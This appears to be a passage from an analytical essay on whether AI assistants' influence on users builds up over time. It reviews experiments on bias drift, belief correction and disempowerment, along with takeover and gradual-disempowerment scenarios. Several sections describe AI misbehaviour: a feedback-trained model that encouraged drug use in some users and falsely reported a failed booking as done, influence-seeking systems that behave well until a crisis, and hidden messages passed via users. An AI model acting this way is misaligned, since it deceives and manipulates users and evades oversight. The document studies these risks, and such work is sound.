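The network exaggerated the bias because people's answers were inconsistent. When a program can find little other pattern in its examples, it does best by giving the more common answer. Glickman and Sharot checked this by training the network on other sets of answers. When they used correct answers but switched 3% of them to "more sad", the network kept a bias of 3 percentage points. When they used random answers with the same lean towards "more sad", it classified every group as more sad.

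The network stayed the same throughout steps 3 and 4 and stored nothing about the participants, so the drift happened entirely in people. The drift also grew over time, which a single before-and-after test could not have shown. It probably had a limit, though. If people were learning to answer as the network did, they would stop at about 65%, and by the end they had moved about three-quarters of the way there from where they started.

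The experiment stopped before training another network on the answers from step 4, which would have completed the loop. It therefore demonstrates each step, but not a bias that keeps growing with each cycle.

People learned less from the same answers when they thought another person had given them:

| Whose answers people saw | Whose they thought they were | "More sad" in first 50 | "More sad" in last 50 |
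|---|---|---|---|
| The network's | An AI's | 50.7% | 61.4% |
| The network's | A person's | 50.5% | 55.3% |
| Other people's | An AI's | 49.0% | 54.6% |

When participants knew they were seeing other people's answers, their bias did not clearly change. Both the network's stronger bias and the label "AI" therefore contributed. Participants who disagreed with what they believed was an AI switched to its answer about a third of the time, whether the answers came from the network or from people. When they knew they were disagreeing with another person, they switched only 11% of the time.

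### The same process can correct people

In a second task, people watched a cloud of dots and estimated what percentage were moving to the right. One program always gave the correct figure, and another was about 25 percentage points too high on average. Again, people gave their own estimate before they saw the program's, so they couldn't simply copy it.

Fifty people who worked only with the biased program gave estimates about 5 points too high on average, and their bias grew by about a point with each block of trials. Another fifty, who worked only with the accurate program, cut their average error by 3.6 points and kept improving. Repeated exposure to an AI can therefore improve people's judgement as well as worsen it.

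The participants had trouble telling which was happening. In a version of the experiment where everyone used both programs, people thought the accurate one had influenced them more, but Glickman and Sharot found that both had influenced them equally. Someone who doesn't notice an influence is unlikely to correct for it before the next session.

AI output can also shift people's judgements without giving advice. Glickman and Sharot asked the image generator Stable Diffusion for pictures of a financial manager, and 85% of the results showed White men. They then had 100 people look at photographs of six people of different races and sexes and pick the person most likely to be a financial manager. At first, participants chose the White man 32% of the time. They chose him more often after seeing the generated pictures, but not after seeing abstract patterns.

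### Advice that people often rejected

A third experiment concerns *base-rate neglect*, the error of giving too little weight to how common something is. Suppose a test detects 80% of breast cancers and wrongly flags 10% of healthy women. If 1% of the women tested have cancer, then of every 1,000 women, 8 with cancer and 99 without it will test positive. A woman who tests positive therefore has only about a 7% chance of having cancer, although many people, including doctors, would estimate a far higher chance.

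von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025), in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, gave 46 people in the UK lists of symptoms and asked whether each patient had a cold, influenza or dengue fever. The instructions made clear that colds were very common and that dengue was very rare in Europe. Everyone judged 60 patients with each of two AI tools. One had learned from equal numbers of cases of each disease, while the other had learned mostly from dengue cases and so diagnosed dengue too often. People gave a diagnosis, saw the tool's and could then revise their own.

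People made a first diagnosis of each patient before seeing the tool's advice. As the session went on, the odds that they chose dengue over a cold in this first diagnosis rose by about 11% with the dengue-heavy tool and fell by 10% over the same number of patients with the balanced tool.

This happened even though people often resisted the biased tool. When their first diagnosis was wrong and the tool's was right, they switched only 12% of the time with the dengue-heavy tool, compared with 55% with the balanced one. A user who rejects much of an assistant's advice may still absorb some of its assumptions about what is normal. If so, Owen could reject many of the assistant's suggestions and still adopt its view of what an ordinary complaint looks like.

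The evidence for this is weaker than for the drift in judging faces. The researchers decided to analyze change over time only after registering their plan, and the sample was small. Each person also used both tools, in random order, so what they learned from the first could have affected their answers with the second.

### How long a corrected belief lasts

These experiments on judgement all ended within a session, but research on corrected beliefs has followed people for longer. Corbett and Tangen (2025), in *AI Tutors vs. Tenacious Myths*, recruited 375 people who believed at least one popular myth about psychology, such as that we use only 10% of our brains. A third discussed the myth they believed most strongly with Claude, which argued against it over three rounds. Another third read a textbook-style passage on the subject, and the rest chatted with Claude about a neutral topic, such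 as whether they preferred dogs or cats.

In this experiment, belief also fell in the neutral group, which narrowed the gap between the groups. Part of that fall was probably a statistical effect, because the researchers had picked each person's highest rating, and unusually high ratings tend to be lower the next time, whatever happens in between.

Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues' reanalysis gives the size of the gap at each test:

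| How much lower belief was after the corrective chat, on a 100-point scale | Straight away | 10 days | 2 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compared with the neutral chat | 36.6 | 29.6 | 20.8 |
| Compared with the textbook passage | 9.8 | 12.9 | 8.2 |

The effect faded much faster at first. About 81% of the original gap with the neutral group remained after ten days, and 57% remained at two months. If the gap had kept shrinking at its initial rate, only 28% would have remained by then.

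The reanalysis doesn't support Corbett and Tangen's conclusion that the chat's advantage over the textbook had disappeared by two months. The advantage was 9.8 points at the start and 8.2 at the end, a change that could easily be chance. Whether the final 8.2 points is statistically significant depends on the method. The textbook passages explained the correct facts without naming the myth, so a passage that attacked the myth directly might have done as well as the chatbot.

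On other topics, the effects fade at very different rates. The British adults who discussed politics with a chatbot lost more than half of the effect within a month, while the shifted moral judgements hadn't measurably faded after two weeks. In a study by Costello and colleagues, which Corbett and Tangen took as their model, three rounds of conversation with an AI reduced over 2,000 people's belief in a conspiracy theory by about 20%, and the effect persisted two months later. In a follow-up, the effect disappeared when the researchers told the AI to persuade people without giving evidence, but remained when the AI gave evidence without trying to persuade.

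That suggests the results may differ partly because a fact someone hadn't known stays with them longer than a well-put argument. Everyday life may also matter, since people hear the other side of a political issue every week but seldom meet anyone who defends the 10% myth. The studies differ in too many other ways to test either idea. Across all of them, though, the effect of a single conversation can last for weeks, longer than most regular users stay away from an assistant.

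### Better beliefs without better judgement

Correcting one belief doesn't necessarily help people judge the next claim. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2026) followed 67 people through three sessions over four weeks. In each session, participants judged whether four news headlines with pictures were real or fake, discussed them with a chatbot that argued for the right answer, and then judged new items alone.

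The chatbot raised accuracy on the items they discussed by 21 percentage points on average. When people had started out wrong, they changed their minds in 81% of conversations. But they did not get better at judging news by themselves:

| Change in unaided accuracy from the first session to the last | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| At the start of the session, before using the chatbot | −6.8 (could be chance) |
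| At the end of the session, on new items | −15.3 |

Rani and colleagues warn that AI may damage people's ability to detect misinformation in the long run. The first row is the better guide to lasting effects because it shows results after two weeks away from the chatbot. It shows no improvement and no clear decline. The larger drop at the end of sessions came almost entirely from failing to spot fakes. The researchers suggest that tiredness or short-term reliance on the chatbot may have contributed, and that people partly recovered between sessions. But given the margins of error, the difference between the two declines is too small to establish that people recovered.

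The study also had no group that judged news without ever talking to the chatbot. People may have put in less effort by the third session. The results exclude 38 of the 105 people who began the study, because they dropped out or failed attention checks.

The way the chatbot talked may have affected how well people could spot fakes on their own. People whose chatbot asked guiding questions tended to be better at spotting them before they got help, while those whose chatbot gave away the answer at the start tended to be worse. These correlations come from a search through 21 conversational strategies, so some could be due to chance, and a chatbot may ask more questions of people who are already doing well. If the pattern is real, it resembles the results on loss of skill, in which people who asked for hints did better later than those who asked for answers.

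### One lasting effect or many that add up

The experiments on judging faces and dots show effects building up within a session, and the research on myths shows an effect lasting for months. Even together, these findings don't show that effects build up over months, because the drift in judging faces might disappear overnight, and a second chat about the same myth might add nothing.

None of these experiments gave people several persuasive sessions, days apart, on the same belief. The misinformation study came closest, but its participants saw new headlines each time. Corbett and Tangen recommend repeated sessions to make corrections last, but they did not test how much repeating a session would add.

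A later session would have to add less than the first. If a session every ten days lowered belief by another 36.6 points and 81% of the effect survived each gap, the total reduction in the stock model would level off at over 190 points, on a scale that only goes up to 100. Later sessions might only restore the part of the effect that had faded, lower belief a little further each time, or leave belief where it was but make the effect fade more slowly.

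To find out, researchers could randomly assign people to one, two, four or eight sessions about the same myth, a week apart, with neutral chats in the remaining weeks. Everyone should have their last persuasive session in the same week, so that people who had only one don't also have longer to forget it. The researchers would measure belief before each session, to see how much of any earlier change had lasted the week, and again one and two months after the last session. A group with only neutral chats would show how much belief changes without persuasion.

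They would also need to separate the effect of repetition from that of new information. An assistant without memory has no record of the arguments it has already used, so it may well repeat them every week. Psychologists have found that people judge a statement more likely to be true when they have come across it before, even if they know enough to reject it. One version of the study could therefore repeat the first week's arguments, and another could use new ones.

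Such a study would have to be large. In Corbett and Tangen's data, beliefs at the two-month test had a standard deviation of about 30 points, so researchers would need about 140 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference between one session and four, and about 560 per group for a 5-point difference. Those figures count only people who stay to the end. In the original experiment, 20% of the neutral group had dropped out by two months, compared with 8% of those who read the textbook passage. Eight weeks of being contradicted would probably drive away the people who were hardest to persuade, which would make the repeated sessions look more effective than they were.

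Using myths would let researchers measure accumulation without giving anyone false beliefs, but the results might not fully apply to falsehoods. Accurate and biased programs influenced people equally when they judged dots. In the conspiracy research, however, the AI persuaded people only when it offered evidence, and an AI arguing for something false has less real evidence to offer.

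## Whether influence builds up in a particular direction

If eight weekly chats about a myth lowered belief in it more than a single chat did, this would show that a chatbot's effects on people can accumulate. Accumulation alone would not show that AI systems were gaining power over people, because the effects would also have to push many people in the same direction and leave them with less control than before.

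### Stories of slow failure

*What failure looks like* (Paul Christiano, 2019) describes two ways AI could go badly wrong without one system suddenly taking over. One involves the difference between goals that are easy to measure and goals that matter. A company can learn by trial and error how to persuade a customer more easily than how to help the customer work out what is true. Machine learning makes trial and error much more powerful, so society increasingly pursues the goals it can measure. In this scenario, police forces end up producing a feeling of security instead of safety, and investors have advisers who convince them that their money has had an impact. Many people sense that something is wrong, but there may never be a point when everyone agrees.

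In the other story, training produces some AI systems that seek influence, and it doesn't remove them because doing the job well is a good way to gain influence. Early on they make themselves useful, for instance by giving sensible advice so that more people consult them. They keep behaving well until society depends so heavily on automation that it could not recover if many systems failed together. After that, they have more to gain from a breakdown than from good behaviour, and a war or a cyberattack could trigger one.

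Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose influence even if no AI system schemes or seeks power. They argue that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well because these systems depend on human work and thought. A government that lives on its workers' taxes has a reason to educate them, and soldiers can refuse orders. If AI does the work instead, institutions have less reason to serve people, even if each firm or ministry adopted AI only to keep up with its rivals. States that live on oil revenue already depend less on their citizens. The changes also reinforce one another, since companies that profit from replacing people can spend the money on lobbying.

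Culture could also lose a safeguard. Ideas that ruined the communities holding them have tended to disappear with them, but an idea that AI systems spread no longer needs thriving human communities to survive. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a set of rough notes on the paper, accepts this point. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) is more critical, pointing out that such scenarios assume AI keeps progressing without interruption while people lose their place in society. Progress might instead stall if the societies funding it fell into disorder.

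| Story | What has to last | Where it can stay |
|---|---|---|
| Easy-to-measure goals | Targets, and the methods that trial and error has found for hitting them | Company policies, training data, model weights |
| Influence-seeking systems | A tendency to seek influence, and people's reliance on the systems that have it | Model weights, users, institutions |
| Gradual disempowerment | The displacement of people from work and decisions | Budgets, laws, skills that nobody learns any more |

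None of these stories needs a chatbot that remembers its conversations.

### Four premises

For an assistant that forgets its users to contribute to such a failure, four things have to be true:

1. What users keep from their sessions persists.
2. Sessions push it in a consistent direction.
3. The result gives AI systems real power, because people defer to them, give them access and find it costly to stop.
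4. Some AI system will be in a position to use that power, even if a different one earned it.

Each premise can look plausible even when all four are unlikely to be true together. If each had a 70% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance of all four being true would be about 24%.

The premise that a chatbot's effects persist is safest for routines and reliance, and weakest for opinions that people argue about. Most of a chatbot's effect on political views disappears within weeks, and friends, newspapers and other chatbots keep pulling people back. But effects have little time to fade in people who return daily, and some hardly fade at all, such as a saved instruction or a job that an employer has left unfilled. Competing influences are also much stronger on some subjects than on others. Plenty of people will argue with Owen about politics, but nobody is urging him to check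 his letters.

### Telling steering from drift

The second premise, that influence builds up in a particular direction, may not hold. People bring all sorts of questions to assistants, and one session may push their views one way and the next session the other way, so that their views drift without a consistent direction.

A simple calculation shows how drift and steering differ. In it, each session moves a user one step towards or away from some opinion, and the effects do not fade.

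| After 100 sessions | Equal chance of either step | 55% chance of a step towards |
|---|---|---|
| Average movement across users | 0 | 10 steps towards |
| Typical spread around the average | 10 steps | 10 steps |
| Users who end up closer to the opinion | 46% | 82% |

Drift can take one person a long way, but it grows with the square root of the number of sessions, while steering grows in proportion to the number of sessions. Between 100 and 400 sessions, the spread from drift doubles from 10 steps to 20, and the average shift from steering quadruples from 10 steps to 40.

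Fading makes steering harder to see. If a tenth of the effect disappears between sessions, the steered average levels off at one step and the spread between users at about 2.3 steps. Nobody could tell from one user's history whether the assistant had a lean. The one-step shift would be unmistakable in an average over 10,000 users. It could matter in an election even if no individual voter noticed it. Researchers would have to compare large groups using different models to detect such a shift.

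### The same lean in every session

The simplest way for influence to build up in one direction is for a model to have the same tendency in every conversation. For example, *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that language models repeatedly rank AI first when people ask for recommendations in several fields. The paper also tests whether models overestimate salaries for AI jobs, including a comparison in which only the job title changes.

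This lean matters more to the slow-failure stories than most leans would, because a user who acts on it puts money, study or work into AI. It also weakens the objection that people switch between products. Switching cancels out a lean only if the products lean in different ways, and models from different companies may share this one.

A model that flatters users by agreeing with them pushes left-wing users further left and right-wing users further right, so their average opinion may not change. Yet users on both sides may become more sure of themselves and fonder of the assistant. Whether flattery has a consistent direction therefore depends on what researchers measure. For an argument about AI gaining power, the important measure is how readily people defer to AI, which could increase among all users even as their opinions move apart.

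### What training on approval rewards

A developer can also make a system's influence build up in one direction without meaning to, by training the system on how people react to it. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, illustrate the problem with an invented user, Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories. If a system shows him some anyway, he rates the experience at −100, but they turn him into a believer, and he rates each later experience at +100. His ratings add up to zero after the second step and are positive in total from the third, so a system that maximises their sum does best by turning Bob into someone he didn't want to become.

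Developers could train the system only on Bob's immediate reaction, so that it gets no credit for what he enjoys later. That removes the reason to convert him, but it can encourage other kinds of influence. Clickbait gets a good reaction at once but reduces the user's trust later, and only a system trained on longer-term reactions learns to avoid it. Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of defining what a system should aim for when people's preferences can change. Each either rewarded some undesirable influence or was so cautious that the best action was often to do nothing.

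An assistant trained on single conversations should have no reason to act now for the sake of a user's next visit. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, show how this protection can fail. They built a game in which a program repeatedly chooses to cooperate or defect. If it cooperates, it loses half a point in the current round and gains a full point in the next. A program that tries to maximize only its current score should always defect, and programs nearly always learned to do so under ordinary training.

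The researchers then trained many programs at once and regularly replaced the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best. Each program's own training still counted only the current round, but many now learned to cooperate. Earlier cooperation had raised those programs' scores by the time of selection, so their habits spread. In another test, without selection, a different training method also produced lasting cooperation in three of five runs. A program that usually cooperates is usually in a good round, so this method can overestimate the value of cooperating.

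Companies could make a similar selection without noticing. A developer might test five versions of an assistant and keep the one whose users are most active a month later. A version that leaves people more attached, or less confident in their own work, might win even though it was trained only on individual replies. Some companies already use behaviour more directly. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes chat models trained for a live product on a mixture of signals, including predictions of user behaviour learned from real use. The main signal is still a model of which replies people prefer, partly because the behavioural data are so noisy.

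Krueger and colleagues also tested a remedy, moving the programs around so that one program's investment benefited another. People who switch between assistants do something similar, because a company gains less from making them dependent if they take that dependence to a competitor. The remedy worked in the simple game but worked poorly in a simulated news service, where selection made users' interests shift faster and further.

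Training for engagement may also be harder than it sounds. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) reports that training directly for predicted long-term retention raised it less than half as much as training for a balanced mix of goals. Rewarding the model when users wrote long messages led to distress and rumination instead of engagement. These results come mostly from simulated conversations, but they are evidence against the idea that a company can make users dependent simply by training for return visits.

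The clearest demonstration of harmful steering also comes from simulated users. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small model, Llama 3 8B, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that other models generated. In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot about temptations such as drug use, and some of them rewarded it for encouragement. Even when only 2% of users rewarded encouragement, the model learned to encourage those users and still gave the rest proper advice. In another setting, it learned to claim that a failed booking had gone through. When the researchers filtered harmful conversations out of the training data, it learned to talk people out of booking instead.

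Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often showed no change, so a developer relying on them could have missed the problem. However, the researchers designed the ratings to be exploitable, and no real people took part. When they trained the model over conversations of up to ten steps, training became unstable and the behaviour got no worse than with one or two steps. The experiment is therefore much better evidence for steering within a conversation than for steering that builds up over months.

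### How often conversations could disempower people

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for such patterns in real use. They had a model rate 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025 for their potential to disempower the user. A conversation had this potential if it could distort the user's picture of reality, replace the user's moral judgement with Claude's, or lead to actions that didn't reflect the user's values. Relying on Claude or losing a skill did not count by itself.

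| What the ratings showed | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort reality | 0.076%, or about 1 in 1,300 |
| Severe potential to distort moral judgements | Between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 |
| Severe potential to distort actions | Between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 |
| Signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief | 0.048% |
| Signs that a user had acted against their own values | 0.018% |

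The figures in the last two rows are probably too low, since people who regret taking advice may never go back and tell the chatbot. Milder cases were more common. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential to disempower the user, compared with under 1% of those about software.

Claude most often validated something users already believed, and seldom invented the distortion itself. Users then built on its answer, and in most of these cases the distortion grew as the conversation went on. When people asked for moral verdicts or messages to send, the pattern was more often stable. One group of users regretted sending messages Claude had drafted, with comments such as "it wasn't me".

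Sharma and colleagues studied change over time in more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential rose, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. The rise roughly coincided with the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but it was too gradual for the releases alone to explain it. It also occurred within the riskiest subjects, so a change in what people talked about can't fully explain it either.

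The researchers don't know what caused the trend. Users may have grown more comfortable telling Claude about their troubles, which would be a human-held effect that could accumulate. Or the mix of people leaving ratings may have changed. For instance, as models make fewer plain mistakes, fewer people complain about them, so other conversations make up more of the sample. The trend concerns Claude's users as a group, so it doesn't show that any individual became more disempowered with use.

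Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, so training on those ratings could push a model towards disempowering users. Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, a program that scores replies during training, on 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering answers. Picking the reply it scored highest out of as many as 32 did not much change the share of disempowering answers, which suggests that on those prompts the preference model neither worsened nor corrected Claude's tendency to disempower people.

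If the severe cases, 1 in 1,300 conversations, are spread evenly across users, someone who has one conversation a day will have a severe one about every three and a half years, and much of its effect may fade before the next. The same rate could also come from a few people having severe conversations every day, and the effects could then build up quickly, but only in them. Sharma and colleagues argue that repeated cases compound, because someone who acts on a distorted belief ends up in circumstances that reflect it. They could not test this because they examined each conversation separately, and they recommend studies that follow people across sessions.

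### What a plan across sessions would need

Planning is the third possible source of direction. An assistant that intended to win someone's trust and later exploit it would need a stable goal. It would also have to know what stage of the plan it had reached, hide some information from the user, and coordinate its actions across sessions. Without a memory feature, it would have to get all of this from three places.

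| What the plan needs | The shared weights | What the user types | Text the user carries over |
|---|---|---|---|
| A lasting goal | Yes, until a new model replaces them | No | Possibly, as an instruction |
| Knowledge of the stage reached | No | Often, but roughly | Yes, if an earlier session recorded it |
| Information hidden from the user | Only general information from training | No | Only if the user can't read it |
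| Coordination between sessions | Yes, if the copies respond alike | Only by describing earlier sessions | Yes |

An assistant may not need to remember what stage a plan has reached if the plan is a rule it can apply in each conversation. For example, it could give honest help to people who seem likely to check its answers and take advantage of those who write "just tell me what to do". The model that Williams and colleagues trained learned a similar rule, using clues in the text to tell which users would reward it. Such a rule would make mistakes, since a user might write a short request because they trust the assistant or because they are late for a meeting.

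Hiding information is harder, since Owen knows what is in his own messages. Notes he pastes in could carry a hidden message, like the encoded text that some chatbot personas exchanged through their users. But he might delete it or ask what it means.

Copies of a model can act alike without communicating, which makes coordination easier than it looks. In Christiano's second story, many systems could turn against humans at the same moment by recognising the same public event. But they would have to judge from text alone whether the event was real, and one copy's mistake could expose the rest.

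The experiment by Krueger and colleagues is the closest demonstration of investment across separate rounds, and it involved no planning. Each program's entire strategy in the game was a single number, its probability of defecting, which training adjusted. The behaviour looked far-sighted because of how the researchers selected the programs. An assistant that seemed to cultivate its users might also be the product of selection, so planning is the least well-supported of the three sources of direction.

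### From influence to power

Even strong influence in one direction might not amount to power, because users can close the window, ignore the advice or try a competitor. An assistant that helps ten million people with their letters has a little influence over each of them, which is very different from controlling a bank or an army.

*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) answers part of this objection. It argues that a system that can only give advice becomes an actor as its user stops second-guessing it. A pre-release test may show that no single answer could do much harm, but the harm an answer can do depends on whether anyone checks it, and that changes with use. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) similarly criticizes safety assessments that focus on dramatic incidents and overlook harm that builds up through everyday use.

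Users who defer to an AI may also give it permission to act, as when a programmer lets an agent run commands without asking each time. Giving up an assistant can also become difficult. Owen's housing association could probably move its notes and instructions to another company's assistant within a week, but it no longer has the staff to work without one. The ability to switch therefore limits the power of any one company's model much more than it limits people's dependence on AI as a whole.

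A consistent direction matters more in some accounts of how people could lose control than in others. Christiano's influence-seeking systems need power they can use, so competition between models with different aims would hinder them. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, by Kulveit and colleagues, people can lose control without any AI system gaining it, and competition makes things worse by forcing everyone to automate. Sharma and colleagues, two of whom also co-wrote that paper, suggest that the individual and social effects might connect because teams of people and AI could outcompete people working alone, even if the teams' work reflected human values less well.

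### When a different model inherits the trust

The last premise allows one AI system to earn people's trust and another to use it. For example, suppose Grace runs Owen's housing association and asks an assistant every week which building firm should get a repair contract. The assistant has no memory, so she pastes in the bids each time. Over two years it makes 100 recommendations, all of them good. At first Grace checks every recommendation against the bids herself. By the end she checks one in ten, and she has not replaced the surveyor who used to do the comparisons.

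The developer then replaces the model but keeps the product's name. The new model favours firms that use a lot of AI, which leads it to recommend a worse bid one week in five. It has no information about the past two years and no plan to exploit them. But Grace trusts its first recommendation as much as she trusted the old model's hundredth.

| Share of recommendations Grace checks | Average time until she finds a bad one | Bad recommendations by then |
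|---|---|---|
| All | 5 weeks | 1 |
| Half | 10 weeks | 2 |
| One in ten | 50 weeks | 10 |

When she does find a single bad contract, it may not change her mind, because it doesn't look like a pattern after about three years of apparently good advice.

In this case, the old model only gave Grace good advice, and that was enough to make her stop checking. This removes part of the difficulty with the second premise, because the earlier sessions only had to make her more willing to defer. They didn't have to push her towards any harmful outcome, since the next model supplied the direction.

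Grace may trust the brand rather than the model, and the company has good reason to protect its reputation by testing each new model. Testing helps catch obvious faults, but it works less well against a bias that standard tests don't measure, and it fails if the company itself introduces the bias, for example to promote its partners. Grace may also notice a change, as Replika's users did overnight. But they noticed a change in how their companions talked to them, and a new model can have different aims while sounding the same as the old one.

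The replacement also reaches everyone at about the same time. If a human adviser with different loyalties took over from a trusted one, only one client would be at risk. A new model can start advising thousands of organisations in the same week, all of which stopped checking the advice they received while they were using the old model. Competing products would limit the damage only if those organisations had a reason to compare them.

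Grace could treat each new model like a new employee and check everything it recommends for the first ten weeks, provided the developer tells her about the change. She would then have an 89% chance of catching a model that goes wrong one week in five, but only a 40% chance of catching one that goes wrong one week in twenty. The checks would not catch an influence-seeking system like the ones Christiano describes, which would give her good advice until a crisis made it worthwhile to stop.
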